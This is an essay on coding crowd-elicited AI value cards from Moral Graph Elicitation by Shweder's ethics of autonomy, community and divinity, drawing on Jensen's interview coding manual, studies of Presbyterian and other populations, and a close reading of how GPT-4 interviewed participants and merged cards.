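# Coding crowd-elicited AI value statements by the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity

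## What is being coded, and why

Moral Graph Elicitation is a procedure for asking the public which values an artificial intelligence (AI) system should follow. Participants tell a chatbot what matters to them, the chatbot condenses each answer into a short text called a value card, and participants then judge whether one card is a wiser guide than another. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a trial of the procedure with 500 Americans. The ethics of autonomy, community and divinity come from cultural psychology, where researchers use them to sort the reasons people give for their moral judgments. Coding a value card by these ethics means deciding whether its value concerns people as individuals (autonomy), as members of groups (community) or as spiritual beings (divinity).

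It can be hard to decide which of the three ethics a card expresses. For example, one participant in the trial considered how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. The resulting card is titled "Religious Adherence" and has the instruction "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs." It lists four things to attend to: situations in which the user's beliefs guide a decision, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them.

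Divinity is the obvious category, and it is probably correct for the person who gave the interview. The participant told the chatbot that life is sacred to God, that the unborn child has a soul, and that the commandment against killing makes no exception for it. But the card covers whatever the user believes, and a secular defender of free choice could also endorse helping people live by their own convictions. The participant noticed that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate the participant's own. The participant's final answer on whether the card was accurate was "Yes but only with fellow Christians." So a coder who reads the interview could reasonably choose a different category from one who reads only the card.

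### The three ethics

The anthropologist Richard Shweder proposed the division in 1990 and developed it in 1997 with Much, Mahapatra and Park. They worked from explanations that Hindu Indians gave of why various actions were right or wrong. According to *The CAD Triad Hypothesis* (Rozin, Lowery and colleagues, 1999), a hierarchical cluster analysis (a statistical method that groups similar items into larger and larger families) showed three main clusters among the themes in those explanations. Rozin and colleagues found the clusters easy for Westerners to understand despite their Indian origin, but left open whether moral concerns would cluster the same way everywhere.

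Shweder summarized the theory in the foreword to Jensen's *Moral Development in a Global World* (2015). Someone defending a judgment gives a reason, then perhaps a reason for that reason, and stops at something that seems obviously good. Shweder calls this a "terminal good". Cultures around the world have many of them, including personal freedom, loyalty, duty and sanctity. The theory groups them into three families, the three ethics, each of which goes with a different picture of what a person is.

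In the ethic of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences and needs. The moral goal is to let individuals satisfy those needs and make their own choices without violating other people's rights or harming their welfare. An act is wrong when it hurts someone or infringes on their freedom. One participant in the American trial wanted ChatGPT to encourage the girl to make her own choice without pressing any other agenda on her, which is clearly an autonomy reason.

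In the ethic of community, a person holds a position in a family, school, workplace or nation. People ought to carry out the duties of their positions and keep the group in good order, and they do wrong when they fail in a duty or disregard the group's hierarchy. Rozin and colleagues used a scenario, reproduced in the textbook chapter *Disgust*, in which an eight-year-old speaks to a teacher the way she speaks to her friends. She harms nobody, and those who object do so because a pupil owes a teacher respect.

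In the ethic of divinity, a person has a soul, or at least a connection to something sacred, and the goal is to come closer to what is pure or holy. Acts are wrong when they show disrespect to God or degrade the person who does them. The participant's statement that life is sacred to God is a reason of this type. Shweder holds that an atheist can also live by ideas of purity and pollution, so this ethic does not require belief in God.

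Jensen and McKenzie describe these as different but compatible conceptions of the moral agent, and a single person will often use all three. The subject under discussion therefore does not determine the category. Suppose three people all think the girl should talk to her pastor, but for different reasons. The first thinks the conversation will help her make up her own mind (autonomy), the second thinks her congregation has a claim to be part of the decision (community), and the third thinks the pastor can tell her what God requires (divinity).

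### Cards, judgments, upgrades and the graph

A value card states one value a participant holds. It has a title, a one-line instruction and a list of "attentional policies", the things a person attends to when choosing by that value. Klingefjord and colleagues include only policies that matter to the person beyond their usefulness for the choice at hand. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but only the wish for a place that allows intimacy would belong on a card.

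To make a wisdom judgment, a participant reads a short story, written by a language model, about someone who used to choose by one card in a certain context and now chooses by another. The participant then answers yes, no or not sure to whether that person became wiser. Here, "wiser" means that the person no longer needs the old value, because the new one clarifies what was important about it or balances it against other concerns.

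When most of the participants who answer agree that moving from one card to another was a gain in wisdom, the researchers draw an arrow, called a value upgrade, from the first card to the second. In the trial, one upgrade ran from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", in the context of a parent whose child lacks motivation.

The moral graph is the network of all the cards and the upgrades between them. The American trial produced a graph of 85 cards and 100 upgrades from three questions, which were about abortion, a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Klingefjord and colleagues propose the graph as a target for training language models, so that a model would answer according to the cards that rank highest in the context.

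### The reason for coding

Much then depends on what the arrows track. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the procedure, published an earlier report on the same trial, *OpenAI x DFT*, that aims for one model that people all over the world can consider wise. The report describes the graph as "a claim to map humanity's wisdom" and presents the claim as plausible even for a graph built by 500 people. But all 500 lived in the United States, and if they kept judging autonomy cards wiser than community or divinity cards, the graph might record what one culture regards as moral progress.

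Psychologists have faced this problem before. Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, the leading one for decades, placed reasoning from the norms of one's community at a middle level and independent reasoning about rights and justice at the top. Rozin and colleagues point to cross-cultural evidence that such theories work less well outside Western middle-class populations. In the foreword to Jensen's volume, Shweder makes a broader complaint that much North American and Western European research defined morality in liberal terms from the start, which made community look like mere convention and divinity look like a topic for students of religion. A moral graph could reproduce Kohlberg's ranking, using votes instead of a theory.

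The trial offers some grounds for the suspicion. "Religious Adherence" is in a branch of the graph whose winning card is "Faith-anchored personal growth". Klingefjord and colleagues say this card directs ChatGPT to consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. They present this as a reduction in ideology. A coder might instead see a shift from God's authority towards the individual's own judgment, or no shift at all, since many believers understand conscience as something God gives them.

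The ranking of the card "Informed Autonomy" is similarly hard to interpret. The card was the most common among participants who had had or considered an abortion, and it rose in the ranking as the researchers counted more participants' arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the procedure surfaces relevant experience. They may well be right, but a general American preference for autonomy would also raise a card with that title, and the ranking alone cannot separate the two explanations.

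The Meaning Alignment Institute, however, found cases in which a Republican and a Democrat chose different values and then agreed that a third was wiser than either. In the follow-up survey, after seeing a neighbouring card that others judged wiser, 89% of participants thought their own card's place in the graph was fair. These results count against the simplest version of the worry, in which secular liberals outvote religious conservatives. They are little evidence against the version that concerns a whole country, because Republicans and Democrats may share assumptions about individual choice that people elsewhere do not. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is untested in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates, and that the language model that writes the stories may introduce its own bias.

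Coding makes the suspicion testable. Once each card is assigned to an ethic, each arrow is a move either between ethics or within one, and a researcher can count the moves and compare the count with what the mix of cards would produce by chance. A strong surplus of arrows into autonomy would support the suspicion. Arrows that ran about equally in both directions, or mostly stayed within a single ethic, would greatly weaken it. The upgrade from discipline to curiosity shows why a glance at the titles isn't enough. The story that participants read presents discipline as a route to achievement and personal growth, which would put both cards under autonomy. If discipline instead meant obedience to one's parents, the upgrade would be a move from community to autonomy.

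A count like this cannot show whether a direction is right or wrong. *There's Some Fetish in Your Ethics*, a philosophical article, distinguishes Shweder's ethics, which organise the types of moral intuition that people have, from an ethical theory, which tries to say which actions are right. Someone who believes that the spread of individual rights is real moral progress would expect a lopsided graph and welcome it, while someone who believes that modern societies have forgotten what they owe to God or to their ancestors would see it as a record of that loss. Shweder does partly take a side, since he argues that a practice is not immoral just because it is illiberal, which he calls "a very big claim". This moral claim is separate from his classification, so a coder can use the categories without accepting it.

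### Whether anyone has done it

No published study appears to have sorted value cards, wisdom judgments or other crowd-written statements of AI values by the three ethics. Klingefjord and colleagues graded participants' opening messages by how ideological they were, and the Meaning Alignment Institute compared political parties, but neither analysis classified the cards by type of moral concern. The studies in Jensen's volume apply the three ethics to the moral outlooks of Finnish and Indian adolescents, Hmong and American evangelical families, and young adults in five countries, but none concerns AI. The volume includes a coding manual that Jensen wrote for interviews. Shweder predicts in the foreword that such coding schemes will "forever be objects of criticism and progressive development", and coding value cards will invite more criticism because they are far shorter than interviews.

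The codings of cards and upgrades here, including those of "Religious Adherence" and "Igniting Curiosity" above, therefore illustrate how the categories apply and are not findings about the American graph.

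## How the original manual codes moral reasons

Jensen first wrote the interview manual in 1991, revised it in 2004, and published it in 2015 as an appendix to *Moral Development in a Global World*. The unit of coding is the moral reason, a single justification a person gives for a moral judgment. Someone who condemns divorce on several grounds therefore receives several codes.

Sorting reasons this way can correct a general impression of how people talk. The sociologist Robert Bellah and his colleagues had concluded that individualism had become the dominant moral language of middle-class Americans. Jensen (1995), in *Habits of the heart revisited*, coded thirty in-depth interviews by the three ethics and found that this was true only of the young adults, who spoke mostly about the rights, interests and feelings of individuals. The midlife and older adults spoke about community and divinity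 as much as about individuals.

### From an interview to a count

*The Moral Reasoning of U.S. Evangelical and Mainline Protestant Children* (Jensen and McKenzie, 2016) applies the manual to interviews with 120 American Presbyterians.

The interviewer first asks for a judgment, for example whether it is morally right or wrong for parents to slap, hit or spank their children. The interviewer then asks for reasons, and whether there are any others. The interviewer also asks participants to clarify vague moral words. If a participant calls spanking harmful, the interviewer asks what kind of harm it does and who suffers it.

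The researchers transcribe the recording word for word. A coder marks each separate reason in the transcript and assigns it to one ethic and one subcode within that ethic. A subcode is a specific type of reason, such as "Rights" or "Scriptural authority".

Finally, the coder counts the reasons under each ethic. Someone who gives two autonomy reasons and one divinity reason about divorce scores two for autonomy, zero for community and one for divinity on that issue. The score measures how often a person draws on each ethic, but not how much each reason matters to them, since a passing remark counts as much as a deep conviction.

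The manual has 44 subcodes, each with a definition and examples. The ones in the table were common among the Presbyterians.

| Ethic | Number of subcodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 15 | Rights; Fairness and reciprocity; Self's interest; Another's physical well-being; Responsibility for self |
| Community | 13 | Social duty; Social order; Collective interest; Important person's authority; Avoiding social sanctions |
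| Divinity | 16 | God's authority; Scriptural authority; Religious/spiritual duty |

Many subcodes have a counterpart under another ethic. Psychological well-being belongs to autonomy when it is that of oneself or another individual, and to community when it is that of a group. Interests are divided the same way. Taking responsibility for oneself is an autonomy reason, but a duty to society is a community reason and a religious duty is a divinity reason. Conscience has one subcode under autonomy and another under divinity, for a God-given conscience. The coder therefore cannot choose the ethic from a word like "duty" or "well-being" alone, but has to know whose well-being is at stake or to whom the person owes the duty.

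The manual requires a reason to be elaborate enough to show which ethic it belongs to. In an invented example, a participant says only that spanking "does damage". This is an autonomy reason if the damage is to the child's confidence, a community reason if it is to the trust that holds a family together, and a divinity reason if it is to the soul of a parent who gives in to anger. Because the phrase fits all three, a coder who tries to choose a subcode will notice that none fits better than the others. Jensen and McKenzie list helping coders notice such vague reasons as one purpose of subcodes. The others are to make sure that the coder does not skip any reason and to keep different reasons apart.

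The interviewer is therefore responsible for resolving most of the ambiguity, and the participant has usually had a chance to explain what they meant before the coder reads the transcript.

Three children in the study gave adequately explained reasons when discussing whether to give money to panhandlers. One worried that the panhandler would spend the money on cigarettes or something else unhealthy, and preferred to give food. This reason is about another individual's physical well-being, which is an autonomy subcode. A nine-year-old boy favoured giving "because God tells us to give things", a divinity reason that fits the subcode for God's authority. A ten-year-old girl argued that Queen Elizabeth would be just as poor if someone took all her things away. Jensen and McKenzie treat this as a fairness reason, which also belongs to autonomy.

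### The Presbyterian study

Half of the 120 participants attended an evangelical church, part of the more conservative wing of American Protestantism, and half attended a mainline church, part of the more liberal wing. Each group had 20 children aged 7 to 12, 20 adolescents aged 13 to 18, and 20 adults aged 36 to 57. Interviews averaged 63 minutes for children, 68 for adolescents and 89 for adults, and nearly all took place in the participants' homes.

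The transcripts came to 3,840 single-spaced pages, about 32 per participant. The coders found 1,817 reasons in them, roughly one every two pages, or 15 per participant. Each reason therefore came with a lot of surrounding talk that could help the coder understand it.

To check reliability, two coders independently coded a random 20% of the interviews. For the choice among the three ethics, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was .84. For the subcodes, the coders agreed 80% of the time. This percentage does not correct for chance, so it is not directly comparable with the kappa, although two people choosing among 44 subcodes would seldom agree by luck. The coders settled their disagreements by discussion.

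These good results show that trained people can apply the three categories consistently to long interviews. But Jensen and McKenzie give no separate figure for the step before classification, in which the coder decides where one reason stops and the next begins. Two coders could agree on the ethic of every reason they both marked and still count different numbers of reasons.

Two coders can share a mistake, so agreement also doesn't show that the codes measure anything real. The comparison between the churches provides some evidence that they do. Evangelicals gave an average of 0.78 divinity reasons per issue, and mainline Protestants gave 0.13. Mainline participants gave more autonomy reasons (1.38 against 0.98) and slightly fewer community reasons (0.86 against 1.00). Scriptural authority was among the most common reasons for evangelicals of every age, but not for mainline participants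 of any age. The researchers saw a Bible in nearly every evangelical home they visited, while mainline homes rarely displayed religious items. The codes therefore separate two groups that also differ in the expected way on other evidence.

Older participants used autonomy reasons less across the whole sample, and mainline Protestants and evangelicals did not differ reliably in this respect. Jensen and McKenzie had predicted that the use of autonomy would decline with age among evangelicals but stay stable among mainline Protestants. As they had predicted, community reasons became more common between childhood and adolescence, rising from 0.56 to 1.05 per issue.

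The divinity subcodes got little use. Jensen and McKenzie identified the most common types of reason by taking each group's most frequent subcodes until these covered half of the group's reasons. This gave 23 subcodes, with 12 from autonomy, 8 from community and 3 from divinity. The other 13 divinity subcodes may be more useful for people who are not American Protestants, and some populations may need concepts that the manual does not include.

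Recent studies in India use the three ethics as a common measure but examine indigenous moral concepts separately. Pandya, Jensen and Bhangaokar (2023), in *Moral reasoning among children in India*, analysed the reasoning of 144 children in both ways. They found that the older children had a rich set of ideas about duty, which raised their use of the ethic of community. Pandya and Bhangaokar (2024), in *The development of moral reasoning in urban high social class families*, did both analyses in interviews with 72 young people, whom they interviewed twice, about four and a half years apart.

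### The question changes the ethic

Five of the six issues in the Presbyterian interviews were public: giving to panhandlers, physically disciplining children, divorce, interracial marriage and capital punishment. Participants judged other people's conduct on these issues. For the sixth, private issue, each participant described an important moral experience of their own and said whether they had acted rightly. These experiences involved lying, friendship, theft, parenting, losing their temper and many other topics.

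The adults reasoned quite differently about the two kinds of issue. The table gives the mean number of reasons per issue that Jensen and McKenzie report.

| Ethic | Evangelical adults, public | Evangelical adults, private | Mainline adults, public | Mainline adults, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| Community | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 1.45 |
| Divinity | 1.19 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

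Mainline adults gave nearly twice as many divinity reasons about their own conduct as about public questions. One woman decided to look for her adoptive mother against her friends' advice because she felt it was right "in the eyes of God". Evangelical adults, by contrast, talked about God more when discussing how people in general should behave. Jensen and McKenzie conclude that mainline adults have made divinity a private matter, while evangelicals think it belongs in public life too. They think the two churches disagree about which moral language a whole society should share.

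Evangelicals used community reasons more for public issues, while mainline Protestants used them more for private ones. Interviewing the mainline adults only about public issues would have made autonomy look like their main ethic, even though they relied mainly on community for private issues.

These figures call for some caution. Each column covers about 20 people, and each private figure is based on one issue per person, while the public figures average five. The private and public issues also differed in subject. Nobody was asked to judge both a stranger's lie and a lie of their own, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the public or private frame from the effect of the topic. Evangelical adults also gave fewer reasons about their private issue, about 2.7 against 3.4 for each public one, even though they gave more autonomy reasons. As a share of their reasons, divinity fell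 only from about 35% on public issues to 29% on private ones, a much smaller drop than in the counts. For mainline adults, the share rose from about 9% to 14%. Jensen and McKenzie adjusted for the total number of reasons in their statistical tests, and the pattern for divinity remained significant.

The ethic people use can also depend on which public issue they are discussing. In *Culture wars*, Jensen (1997) interviewed 60 fundamentalist and 60 mainline Baptists about divorce, abortion and other issues. Overall, the fundamentalists used autonomy less and divinity more than the mainline Baptists. But Jensen and McKenzie, citing this study, note that evangelicals used more autonomy reasoning about abortion than about other public issues. They suggest that evangelicals may do this to persuade a wider public that is familiar with individualist language. A simpler possible explanation is that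 opponents of abortion often argue that it kills an individual with a right to life, which is an autonomy reason even when the speaker is devout.

Both findings matter for coding a moral graph. Participants in the American trial of Moral Graph Elicitation said how ChatGPT should treat other people, which is closer to a public issue than to a private one. If the Presbyterian pattern carries over, mainline believers would give fewer divinity reasons than they would about their own decisions, and evangelicals would give more. One of the trial's three questions was about abortion, a topic on which religious participants may be unusually ready to talk about individuals. No one has tested either effect on value cards. Still, a researcher who finds few divinity cards in a graph should check whether the questions discouraged them before concluding that the participants care little about divinity.

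### Why the rating scales cannot replace the manual

Jensen's volume contains three other instruments for studying the ethics: the Community, Autonomy, and Divinity Scale (CADS), the Ethical Values Assessment (EVA) and the Three Ethics Reasoning Assessment (TERA). None of them can replace a coding manual, because they serve a different purpose.

The CADS measures how strongly a person endorses each ethic. *Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale items and coding, English version, 2011* (Guerra and Giner-Sorolla, 2011) lists 44 phrases, which only coincidentally matches the number of subcodes in the manual. Half of the phrases give reasons an action is right, such as "it expresses personal choice and liberty" or "it respects family traditions". The other half give reasons an action is wrong, such as "it is against the scriptures". Respondents rate each phrase from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The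 scoring key assigns 16 phrases to community, 10 to autonomy and 18 to divinity. In an earlier version, respondents rated how important each standard was to their judgments, but Guerra and Giner-Sorolla changed the instructions because some participants found them hard to understand.

The EVA, by Jensen and Laura Padilla-Walker, consists of statements about how people should live, such as "I should be fair to other individuals" for autonomy and "I should aim to live a holy life" for divinity. Jensen's TERA, as its name indicates, assesses how people reason.

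Surveys with such scales support the three-way division, which is useful evidence that the categories are more than a convenience for coders. Jensen and McKenzie cite a nationally representative survey of American adults and smaller samples from Brazil, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which people's answers separated into groups that fit the three ethics.

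But a rating scale requires a respondent, and a text contains no ratings. A value card's author could fill in the CADS, but the scores would describe the author, not the card. A deeply religious parent, for example, might score high on divinity and still write a card about encouraging a child's curiosity. A coder could answer on the author's behalf, but would have to guess most of the 44 ratings. The scores also wouldn't identify a single ethic, because a respondent can rate every phrase highly.

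The scales also don't allow follow-up questions. On the CADS, the phrase "it is unnatural" always counts towards divinity, even if the respondent is thinking about biology. An interviewer using Jensen's method would ask what the respondent meant.

A project could still use a scale alongside the manual. If participants who scored high on the scale for divinity also wrote more of the cards that coders placed under divinity, the scores would be independent evidence for the coding.

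### Sorting a single sentence

In 1999, Rozin and colleagues asked students to sort one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing into the three ethics, without an interview to draw on. They mainly wanted to know whether people respond with contempt to violations of community, anger to violations of autonomy and disgust to violations of divinity, so they needed clear examples of each kind of violation.

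They wrote most of the situations themselves, using their own understanding of Shweder's ethics, and took some from an early version of the work by Shweder and his colleagues. They analysed 27 of the original 46 situations and dropped the rest because they had little moral content, repeated another situation or turned out to be ambiguous about the facts. They classified 12 of the 27 as violations of community, 10 as violations of autonomy and 5 as violations of divinity. A teenager who starts dinner before everyone else has food was a community violation, someone edging ahead in a long line was an autonomy violation, and a person touching a corpse was a divinity violation.

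Then 36 American and 100 Japanese students read a short paragraph about each ethic and sorted the situations. They could name more than one ethic or answer that none applied, but the analysis used only their first choice.

American and Japanese respondents agreed far less about which ethic fit each situation than Rozin and colleagues had hoped. On average, the most popular ethic for a situation received 43% of the American answers and 40% of the Japanese answers. In each country, 19 of the 27 situations met a fairly mild standard of consensus, which required the leading ethic to get at least as many answers as the other two combined.

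Even so, American and Japanese students had the same most popular ethic for 19 of the 27 situations. The share of students who chose a given ethic for each situation also correlated strongly across the countries, at .80 for community, .74 for autonomy and .71 for divinity. So when many Americans put a situation under community, many Japanese students usually did too, even though individuals within each country disagreed.

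The students often disagreed with the researchers as well. The most popular American answer matched the researchers' own classification in 18 of the 27 situations, and the most popular Japanese answer in 15. Most of the mismatches were in the ten situations that the researchers considered autonomy violations, where the Americans matched them on five and the Japanese on two. For example, students in both countries saw edging ahead in a line as a community violation, presumably because it breaks a shared rule, while the researchers saw it as a violation of the rights of the people waiting. The researchers classified a salesman calling a new customer by their first name as a community violation because it disregards social hierarchy, but the most popular Japanese answer was autonomy.

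On average, only about 22% of American students put the researchers' divinity situations under divinity, and more than half thought that no ethic applied. Rozin and colleagues attribute this to divinity's small role in the moral thinking of educated Americans. If they are right, untrained American coders would probably miss divinity where it is present.

Rozin and colleagues do not think the results count against Shweder's theory. In their view, the ethics are clear as concepts, but people can interpret the same event in several ways. Someone who thinks elders have a right to respect can treat rudeness to an elder as a violation of that right, and so of autonomy, although it is plainly an offence against the community too. Someone who believes the dead have rights can say that missing their mother's funeral harms her.

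The students' 43% is not directly comparable to the kappa of .84 in the Presbyterian study. The first is the average share of votes for the most popular answer in a large group, and the second is the agreement between two people after a correction for chance. The tasks also differed. Jensen and McKenzie's coders had a full manual, while the students had three paragraphs, and Rozin and colleagues suggest that this minimal training may explain the low agreement. The coders also read reasons that participants had stated and explained. The students read only what someone had done, so they had to imagine why an onlooker would object, and different students imagined different reasons. More training might have made the students more consistent, but they still would not have known which reason a real onlooker would have given.

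## How value cards and wisdom judgments are produced

People who code value cards have an advantage over the students in Rozin and colleagues' sorting study, because every participant in Moral Graph Elicitation talks to an interviewer about what matters to them. But GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, conducts the interview and writes the card. It then compares the card with earlier participants' cards and sometimes replaces it with one of those. Coders therefore see a participant's reason only if it is preserved through all of these steps.

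### The question and the interview

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited their 500 participants through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of the three questions. The chatbot then asked them to help work out how ChatGPT should respond to such a question and what it should consider. The median participant finished the whole process, including judging other people's cards, in 15 minutes, much less time than Jensen and McKenzie's interviews took.

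The opening question asks how a chatbot should treat a stranger, not whether or why abortion is wrong. Someone who thinks abortion is a grave sin may still want ChatGPT to listen kindly and leave the decision to the girl, and their card would then look like an autonomy card. The card would fairly record what they want from ChatGPT but would be a poor guide to what they think about abortion. The Presbyterian adults reasoned differently about public and private issues, and here the adviser is a machine, which is a further complication. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may differ from those for a person in the same role, such as a therapist.

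During the interview, GPT-4 tries to find out what the participant pays attention to when making this kind of choice, usually by asking directly. If the participant answers with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 can ask what good thing the rule is meant to enable. It can also ask for a story from the participant's own life or, if they can't think of one, about someone they admire. It then checks that what the participant attends to matters to them in itself, not just as a means to an end. A separate prompt turns the result into a card, and the participant can ask for changes. About 97% of participants got as far as a card.

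These questions can make a vague word much easier to code. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards that could all come from people who say they value honesty. On the "Epistemic Humility" card, the person attends to the limits of their evidence. On "Honest Exchange", they look for ways to let the other person share what they know. On "Embodied Authenticity", they notice whether their words match their inner sense of truth. The word "honesty" alone could belong to any of the three ethics, but the last card is a good candidate for autonomy.

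The interview also filters out rules and norms, which Klingefjord and colleagues do not count as values. In an example from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a participant says the girl should talk to her local religious leader. The institute calls this a rule and suggests that the reason for it may be that she should have wise mentors in her life. This rewording replaces the religious leader with any wise adviser. It removes a divinity reason if the participant trusted the leader to speak for God, or a community reason if they thought the leader of a congregation should have a say in its members' decisions.

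This filter may not affect the three ethics equally. Jensen's manual counts an appeal to authority or duty as a moral reason even if the person has no further reason. In Shweder's terms, a commandment can be a terminal good. But the Institute holds that religious rules often exist to protect an underlying value, which is usually "more universal". It admits in a footnote that some rules have no underlying value, and says that the chatbot then tends to find something else the participant cares about. So someone whose only reason is that God forbids abortion may get a card about something else.

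The Institute treats secular slogans the same way. It traces "Her body, her choice" to the idea that people have to live with their decisions. This idea is still about an individual and her choice, so a coder would probably keep it under autonomy. Two examples do not establish a pattern, but they suggest that the filter may preserve autonomy better than divinity.

Klingefjord and colleagues have some evidence that participants did not feel misrepresented. They asked participants whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and found no correlation between the answers and how ideological a participant's opening message had been. The filter therefore probably didn't force religious or political participants into positions they rejected. The finding is weaker evidence that the cards preserved participants' reasons, since people can recognise themselves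 in a card that leaves most of their reasons out.

### What happened to the reasons in one interview

Klingefjord and colleagues print only one complete transcript, the interview behind "Religious Adherence". It is an extreme case, because its opening message was graded the most ideological of all the answers about abortion. The grading prompt listed "strong normative judgments about the lives of others" as one sign of ideology, whereas Jensen's interviewers deliberately ask for such judgments.

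The participant's opening message gave religious reasons against abortion and claimed that the baby feels pain and that abortion would be murder. GPT-4 summarised this as valuing life as sacred and following religious teachings, and asked for a personal story. An interviewer using Jensen's method would have asked what made abortion murder, or whether the pain would matter even if there were no soul.

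The participant replied with the commandment against killing, so GPT-4 asked again for a difficult decision of their own. They recalled a time in college when they thought they were pregnant, and said they would have had an abortion because they were more concerned about themselves. Since then they had matured in their faith and stopped being pro-choice. When GPT-4 asked what they attended to when they looked back, they said they now thought about how others would feel, and that at the time they had been scared and had not fully considered the outcome of their actions. They added that these thoughts would help if they remembered to look to the Bible for guidance. GPT-4 then asked whether consulting the Bible made them feel more confident and more aligned with their values, and they agreed.

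The table compares the participant's main reasons with the finished card. The codes are illustrations.

| What the participant said | Possible code | What remains on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Jesus would not want the abortion, and the commandment makes no exception for babies | Divinity (God's authority; Scriptural authority) | The user's "religious beliefs", whatever they are |
| Life is sacred to God, and the baby has a soul | Divinity | Nothing |
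| The baby feels pain | Autonomy (Another's physical well-being) | Nothing |
| Abortion is murder | Autonomy or divinity, depending on why | Nothing |
| People should think of how others would feel | Autonomy or community, depending on who the others are | Nothing |
| The Bible keeps Christians on the right path | Divinity (Scriptural authority) | The user's "religious beliefs", whatever they are |
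| Other religions are false, so encouraging them would be a lie | Divinity | Nothing, and the instruction implies the opposite |

Every reason about the unborn child is gone, including the pain, which was the participant's clearest autonomy reason, so the losses extend beyond divinity. Only general support for living by one's religion remains, and the participant never argued for that.

The card also contains things that the participant did not say. One line is about feelings of "loyalty and blessing", but the participant used neither word. Another, about the consequences of not following one's beliefs, may come from the participant's remark about not considering the outcome of their actions, though they were probably thinking of the outcome of an abortion. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech*, the interviewer double-checks that it is not planting values in people's minds.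 In this transcript, GPT-4 put loyalty and blessing on the card without asking about either.

When GPT-4 showed the card, the participant answered "Yes exactly", but only if the user was a Christian. GPT-4 replied that the card was specific to the participant and would not guide conversations with all users, and that ChatGPT would respect other users' beliefs too. The participant then rejected the card, repeating that they could not encourage anyone to follow a false god. After GPT-4 asked them to think only of their own conversations with ChatGPT, they accepted the card for fellow Christians, a restriction that the printed card does not mention.

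GPT-4's reassurance does not fit the project's purpose. The researchers want one graph to guide a model's answers to everyone, so a card for helping users adhere to their religion could guide an answer to a Muslim, which the participant had objected to. The participant's final "yes" is good evidence that they want ChatGPT to support Christians in their faith, but it is not evidence that they endorse the card as written.

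### Merging similar cards

A participant may also get a card that GPT-4 wrote for somebody else. The researchers kept a pool of "canonical" cards, initially empty. Whenever GPT-4 finished a new card, the software searched the pool for cards with similar attentional policies, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). A language model then judged whether any of these cards expressed the same value. If one did, the participant saw that card instead of the new one and said how well it represented them. If none did, the new card joined the pool.

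Because cards were merged, 500 participants produced only 85 cards, or nearly six participants per card. The first person to express a value set its wording for everyone who expressed it later. To describe the participants, a coder would have to weight each card by the number of people whose values were merged into it. For example, Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and 22% of these, about 13, led to "Informed Autonomy", while another card may have come from one person. To describe the graph itself, a coder can count each card once.

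The criteria for merging two cards are strict. Someone following one card must pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other, and each author must feel that the other's card fully captures what they care about. The cards must also be similarly detailed, and their authors would have to see any remaining difference as an oversight. If the model applied these rules well, it would not merge a card about the soul into one about emotional support.

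The researchers checked the merged cards with the participants, and 95% felt well represented. This suggests that most merges were reasonable, but rare cards could still have been merged badly. If many of the remaining 5%, about 25 of the 500 participants, held unusual religious values, merging could have removed much of the divinity content from the graph while hardly affecting the 95% figure. Klingefjord and colleagues do not say which participants were dissatisfied.

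The search for similar cards also ignored the title and the instruction. In a 2024 talk, Klingefjord said that these were generated and not very important, and that the attentional policies were what mattered. That makes sense for the project, but a card with religious content only in its title could easily merge with a secular one.

The finished cards are general enough to apply to other topics. In an extra step, participants saw cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two, and selected the ones that would be wise to apply. They chose 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. This generality is useful in an alignment target, which has to cover situations that nobody discussed, but it is a drawback for coding because a card written in response to the abortion question may contain nothing about the participant's view of abortion.

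### From two cards to an arrow

A language model also selects which cards participants compare. It is prompted to group cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of the same thing. For each pair, GPT-4 names something meaningful that both values are about, explains what the second clarifies about the first, and writes the story. It also writes a short label for the context, such as "When advising someone in distress". Each participant judges three stories, which the software picks to be close in theme to the participant's own card.

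This selection probably keeps moves between ethics rare. Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish a gain in wisdom from a "shift in focus", in which a person decides that some other fundamental good matters. Their example is a move from igniting a child's curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment. Participants considered neither wiser, so the graph has no arrow between them. But if curiosity belongs to autonomy and the family environment to community, a pair like this would show whether participants rank one ethic above another. A graph with few arrows between ethics may therefore reflect how the pairs were chosen more than what participants think. To separate the two, a researcher would need a list of every pair that participants saw, including those that did not become arrows.

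Participants judged stories close to their own card, so those who compared "Religious Adherence" with another card were probably more religious than the sample as a whole. This gives some protection against a secular majority outvoting believers on religious questions, but it also means that an arrow records the opinion of a small group with related concerns, not all 500 Americans in the sample. With three stories each, the participants made at most 1,500 judgments. If all of these had gone to the 100 upgrades, each upgrade would have received 15 on average.

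The two published accounts of the trial differ in some details. The 2024 paper by Klingefjord and colleagues lists three possible answers to a story. The Institute's 2023 report lists four, including one for unrelated or parallel values, which would help identify shifts in focus. The 2023 report also counts only 71 possible arrows with enough votes, of which the researchers dropped 2 because participants disagreed about the direction. The 2024 paper reports 100 upgrades and says that unresolved conflicts led to omissions about 4% of the time. Anyone who codes the graph should therefore say which version of the data they used.

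### Statements that participants write themselves

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI), a 2023 public input project, collected statements without an interview. Participants submitted them on Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's comments, and statements with broad support went into a list of principles for training a model. Participants wrote the statements in their own words, so a coder does not have to work out what a language model added or removed.

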